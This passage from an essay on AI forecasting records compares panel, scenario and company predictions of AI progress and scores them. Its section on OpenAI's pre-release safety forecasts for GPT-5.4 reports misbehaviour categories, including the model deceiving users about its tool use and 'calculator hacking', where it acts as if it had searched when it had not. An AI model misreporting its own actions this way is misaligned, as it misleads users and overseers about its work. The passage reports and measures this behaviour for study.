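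The victory shows that the methods worked as a whole, but two of them, combining and adjusting forecasts, happen after people have submitted their numbers. They can improve a group's forecast without making anyone in it a better forecaster. The project's untrained first-year participants scored about 0.21, close to Open Philanthropy's 0.217, though on different questions.

Finding good forecasters may be easier than creating them. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* summarises research in which accuracy on earlier questions best predicted a person's later success, ahead of intelligence and personality, with tests of subject knowledge last. The project used past accuracy to select the top 2% of its participants, whom it called superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that giving more weight to people with good records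 can substantially improve a combined forecast, but that nobody has yet worked out how to do this for long-range questions.

### Panels on AI

Forecasters with good records in other fields have found AI progress hard to predict. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters, recruited through the prediction platform Hypermind, were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

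The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 showed the same pattern. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, made forecasts about threats to humanity on 172 questions covering periods from a few years to the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 to resolve. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. By the odds rule used for Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, the result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. Both groups still did badly on that question, with Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

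Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, including those on three benchmarks on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts gave them 24.6%. But the experts were less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide removed by direct air capture in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and the true figure of 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their better results on AI may reflect general optimism about technology as much as special insight. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

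Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming nothing changes or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and these rules do well on such questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. It probably beat the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

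The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risks to trust, but the correlations were all close to zero. The test was weak, because 38 partly related questions measure individual skill poorly, and a noisy measure makes any real correlation look smaller. For now, a forecaster's results on the resolved questions give little reason to prefer their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100.

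Other forecasters have done better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI and many of them expecting rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
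| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer-use tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast may be less remarkable than it looks next to the best score listed at the start, which was 2%. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks later. People who knew about o3 had a much easier question, which is a good reason to record the exact date of each answer and what information the forecaster had been given.

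The survey's starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The survey listed $4.7 billion, while actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also answered four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The fourth question, on persuasion, had a median of 40%, but the organisers annulled it because OpenAI dropped the category. Had OpenAI kept the category and left its rating unchanged, the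 average would have been 0.23, slightly better than always saying 50%. Four questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks new questions. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts the panel at more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One early question was what share of American work hours would be assisted by generative AI. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the experts' forecast for 2025 as 4%, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the outcome as 5.7%. The experts answered before November 2025, when most of the year was over, so they somewhat underestimated even current use.

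Late in 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most members expected. The score had reached 94% by September.

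These early results probably exaggerate how pessimistic the panel was, since forecasts that are too low get settled before those that are too high. For example, Todd's own forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion may still turn out to be too high. But the Olympiad and work-hours forecasts had reached their deadlines and were also too low.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.86 and the panel's has a score of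 0.16, but this does not show that the panel anticipated the result any better, because its question allowed another thirteen years and its score would have been the same if the proof had arrived in 2039.

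## AI researchers and companies stating forecasts in advance

AI companies know things about their next models that outside forecasters do not, such as how much computing power they will use and how well smaller versions perform. Several researchers have therefore asked the companies to record their own forecasts.

### Who wants these forecasts

OpenAI recorded forecasts in advance for GPT-4, a language model it released in 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers fitted curves to the results of much smaller models and extended them to GPT-4's size. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, they accurately predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth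 of its computing power.

The researchers registered their predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, "using only information available prior to training". Outsiders can't verify that they used only this information, because training may already have been under way. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published a graph for one group, where the prediction was very accurate. They published no graphs for the other five, but said the predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

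OpenAI also announced a more ambitious plan to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept to the plan. No public register of such predictions for its later models is easy to find.

For safety reasons, others want forecasts made before a model is trained. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release is too late, because by then someone could have stolen it or misused it inside the company. METR wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do, and not to develop models they could not handle safely.

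At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models, including "before and during training" as appropriate. Belfield (2025) suggests in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that companies state in advance how capable they expect a model to be and whether it will approach any of their risk thresholds. They could also give the training dates, the computing power and a description of the data, which would help outsiders check the forecast. For example, if a company predicted modest capabilities but planned an enormous training run, outsiders could ask why.

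*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, a company states what results would have changed its conclusion about a model's risk, and whether it registered those conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. The company also predicts how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, and roughly when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold. STREAM grades only what companies disclose, so under a literal reading, a company that truthfully reported registering nothing would get full marks for registration.

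Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wants companies that forecast a distant milestone to make intermediate predictions too. Ideally, the company would predict events that sceptics do not expect, so that both sides learn something before the final deadline.

### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared actual progress on each quantity with the scenario's, and their overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace.

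The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how one averages these results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. They preferred the lower figure because they are less uncertain about computing power than about what AI will be able to do with it. Their reason is sensible, but the weighting would have been more convincing if they had published it with the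 scenario. If the result is used to adjust the scenario's dates, an event placed 24 months away would take 37 months at 65% of the pace, but 29 months at 84%.

A misdrawn graph caused an even larger discrepancy. It showed predictions of AI's coding "time horizon", the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Progress was at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the published curve, and at 1.04 when measured against a central trajectory from the authors' underlying model. The score should use the published curve, because readers saw that curve in April 2025. The comparison with the model's trajectory is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model, and the authors reported both figures.

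In July 2026, after more data had come in, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the overall pace was more like 75%. A fuller regrading that summer put it at roughly 70–90% but left out some of the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so its figures and the original 65% cover different sets of predictions.

These percentages don't measure calibration, because the scenario gives one path without a probability for each step. Todd notes that the path is the one the authors thought most likely, rather than their median forecast. If AI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier, the most likely date will be earlier than the median, so the authors should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

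Their medians have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for when coding would be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had contributed more sceptical estimates to AI 2027, had forecast superhuman coders for 2032. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of them moves the date to 2031 and finds an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and events. The same forecaster admits that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many of its details were right or how close they were.

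### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy. In a blog post about them, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic was more cautious in the submission itself, writing only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, whereas "could" might mean 25%.

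Greenblatt's checkable version lists three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help
- do the remote work of scientific research at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. This does not settle how to judge the forecast if AI can do only one of the three by then. He regards automating AI research as the minimum and the easiest to judge, at least for people working at AI companies.

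In late 2025 Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the odds rule used for Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet would favour Greenblatt by 0.94 ÷ 0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. If it does, the rule would favour Anthropic by 0.50 ÷ 0.06, or about 8 to 1. If Anthropic meant only 25%, Greenblatt's advantage if powerful AI doesn't arrive would fall to 1.25 to 1. Anthropic therefore loses little credit if its vaguely worded forecast is wrong, but it can also claim less if the forecast is right.

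Greenblatt knew of no intermediate predictions from Anthropic for early 2026 beyond Amodei's remarks about AI writing code, so he constructed his own by working backwards from March 2027. On his timeline, AI makes research engineers at AI companies 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and about five times by September. By December 2026, it can do virtually all of their work. Greenblatt himself expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the timeline put it in March 2026. Anthropic never endorsed these steps, so missing one would not refute its forecast, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the speed-ups may be hard to judge.

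The forecast remains open as of December 2026. Greenblatt reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view. Greenblatt has since moved somewhat towards it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that he had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects it to be a decent amount faster. His probability may well now be above 6%. Any later scoring should still include the original 6%, alongside dated updates, because that was his forecast when the disagreement was widest.

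### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called these "internal goals and goal timelines" and warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Greenblatt noted at the time that it was unclear how confident OpenAI was, or to what extent the 2028 date was a prediction rather than an ambition.

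On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that people can direct to complete "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed, so a system that completed a third of such tasks and one that completed nearly all of them could both qualify.

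OpenAI set this goal, directed the work towards it and decided whether it had succeeded. Open Philanthropy's staff were in a similar position when they forecast whether they would want to renew a grant. The announcement is evidence that OpenAI's systems became more useful for research, but only weak evidence that the company can predict AI progress. OpenAI also didn't state a probability, so no one can calculate a Brier score. For the 2028 goal, it could still publish a probability, a set of tasks, a required success rate and the name of an outside judge.

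The announcement is also relevant to Anthropic's forecast. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, so ten months before Greenblatt's test date, AI at one leading company was not yet doing research with virtually no human help.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

OpenAI researchers made much more precise forecasts about GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, including producing hateful content and deceiving users about its use of tools. The researchers took real conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another AI model graded the replies, and the share showing each kind of misbehavior was the forecast.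 After release, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4.

They filed their hypotheses, forecasts and scoring rule on a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the release. Their main hypothesis was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They also expected to beat forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 categories.

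On 20 April, after the release, the researchers filed new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. They first looked at the outcomes the next day. Only their March forecasts were filed before the release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

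For each category the score was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of misbehaving replies among the N sampled. As with the Brier score, lower is better, and forecasters do best on average by giving their true estimate. The table shows the simulation's average score minus that of each alternative, multiplied by 100,000, so negative numbers favour the simulation. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if neither method were really better.

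| Version | Compared with no change | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March, before release | +4.8 (p = 0.64) | −5.8 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed 20 April, outcome-blinded | −7.8 (p = 0.20) | −9.2 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | +3.2 (p = 0.66) | −6.1 (p = 0.047) |

No version gives good evidence that the forecasts did better than assuming no change. The comparison with Challenging Prompts looks better, but its strongest result, from April, is partly due to an error. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Readers can see how much the results depended on those corrections only because the versions were filed.

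The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In the final figures, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Compared with a perfect forecast, this miss alone added about 3.7 to the simulation's average in the table's units, more than the 3.2 by which the simulation trailed the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast was not perfect for this category either. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that fixing these would have left no forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

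The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed substantially. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The researchers also report that it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of at least that size in disallowed content, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. Only four of the 13 come from GPT-5.4, and the rest come from analyses of earlier models, done after the outcomes already existed.

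### Objections and replies

Companies may worry that publishing forecasts would help their rivals. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A capability forecast based on the same evidence could raise the same concern. Belfield accepts that expected capabilities can be commercially sensitive, since they may reveal how well a model will perform and what it costs to build.

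A company can avoid this problem by giving the forecast to a trusted third party. Belfield suggests governments, and McCaslin and colleagues would let companies register their conditions privately with any credible third party. For sensitive details, they suggest a body such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement the company would include in its report. A hash commitment would also prove the date without revealing the forecast, but a third party can check that the wording is clear and ask whether the company has filed other versions elsewhere.

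The arrangement works only if the third party can publish its conclusions. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can thus disagree with a company in public even when much of the evidence stays private, although readers cannot check that evidence themselves.

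Another objection is that company forecasts are marketing, because dramatic predictions attract investors and customers. Todd finds less exaggeration than this suggests. He concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, company leaders were mostly the only forecasters who were too optimistic, and "only a little", while nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred. As a rule of thumb, he says, what leaders predicted within six months happened in six to 18 months. That error is small compared with those of forecasters who were wrong by years, but it could badly mislead someone planning around a six-month deadline. Todd also judges public statements, many of them loosely worded, rather than a complete set of recorded forecasts.

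A precise forecast is scored the same way whatever the company's motive for making it. Marketing is a bigger problem when the wording is vague, because a company can get attention by saying "we expect" and, if the prediction fails, point out that it also said "could". Asking for a probability and resolution criteria removes most of that advantage.

Forecasts can also become targets. This can be good, because a company that has predicted a low rate of misbehaviour has a reason to fix the model. But it also has a reason to use a more lenient grader, which is why OpenAI's researchers settled their grading procedure before looking at the outcomes. For goals such as the research intern, a company could also forecast when its competitors will reach the same milestone, a date it has much less influence over.
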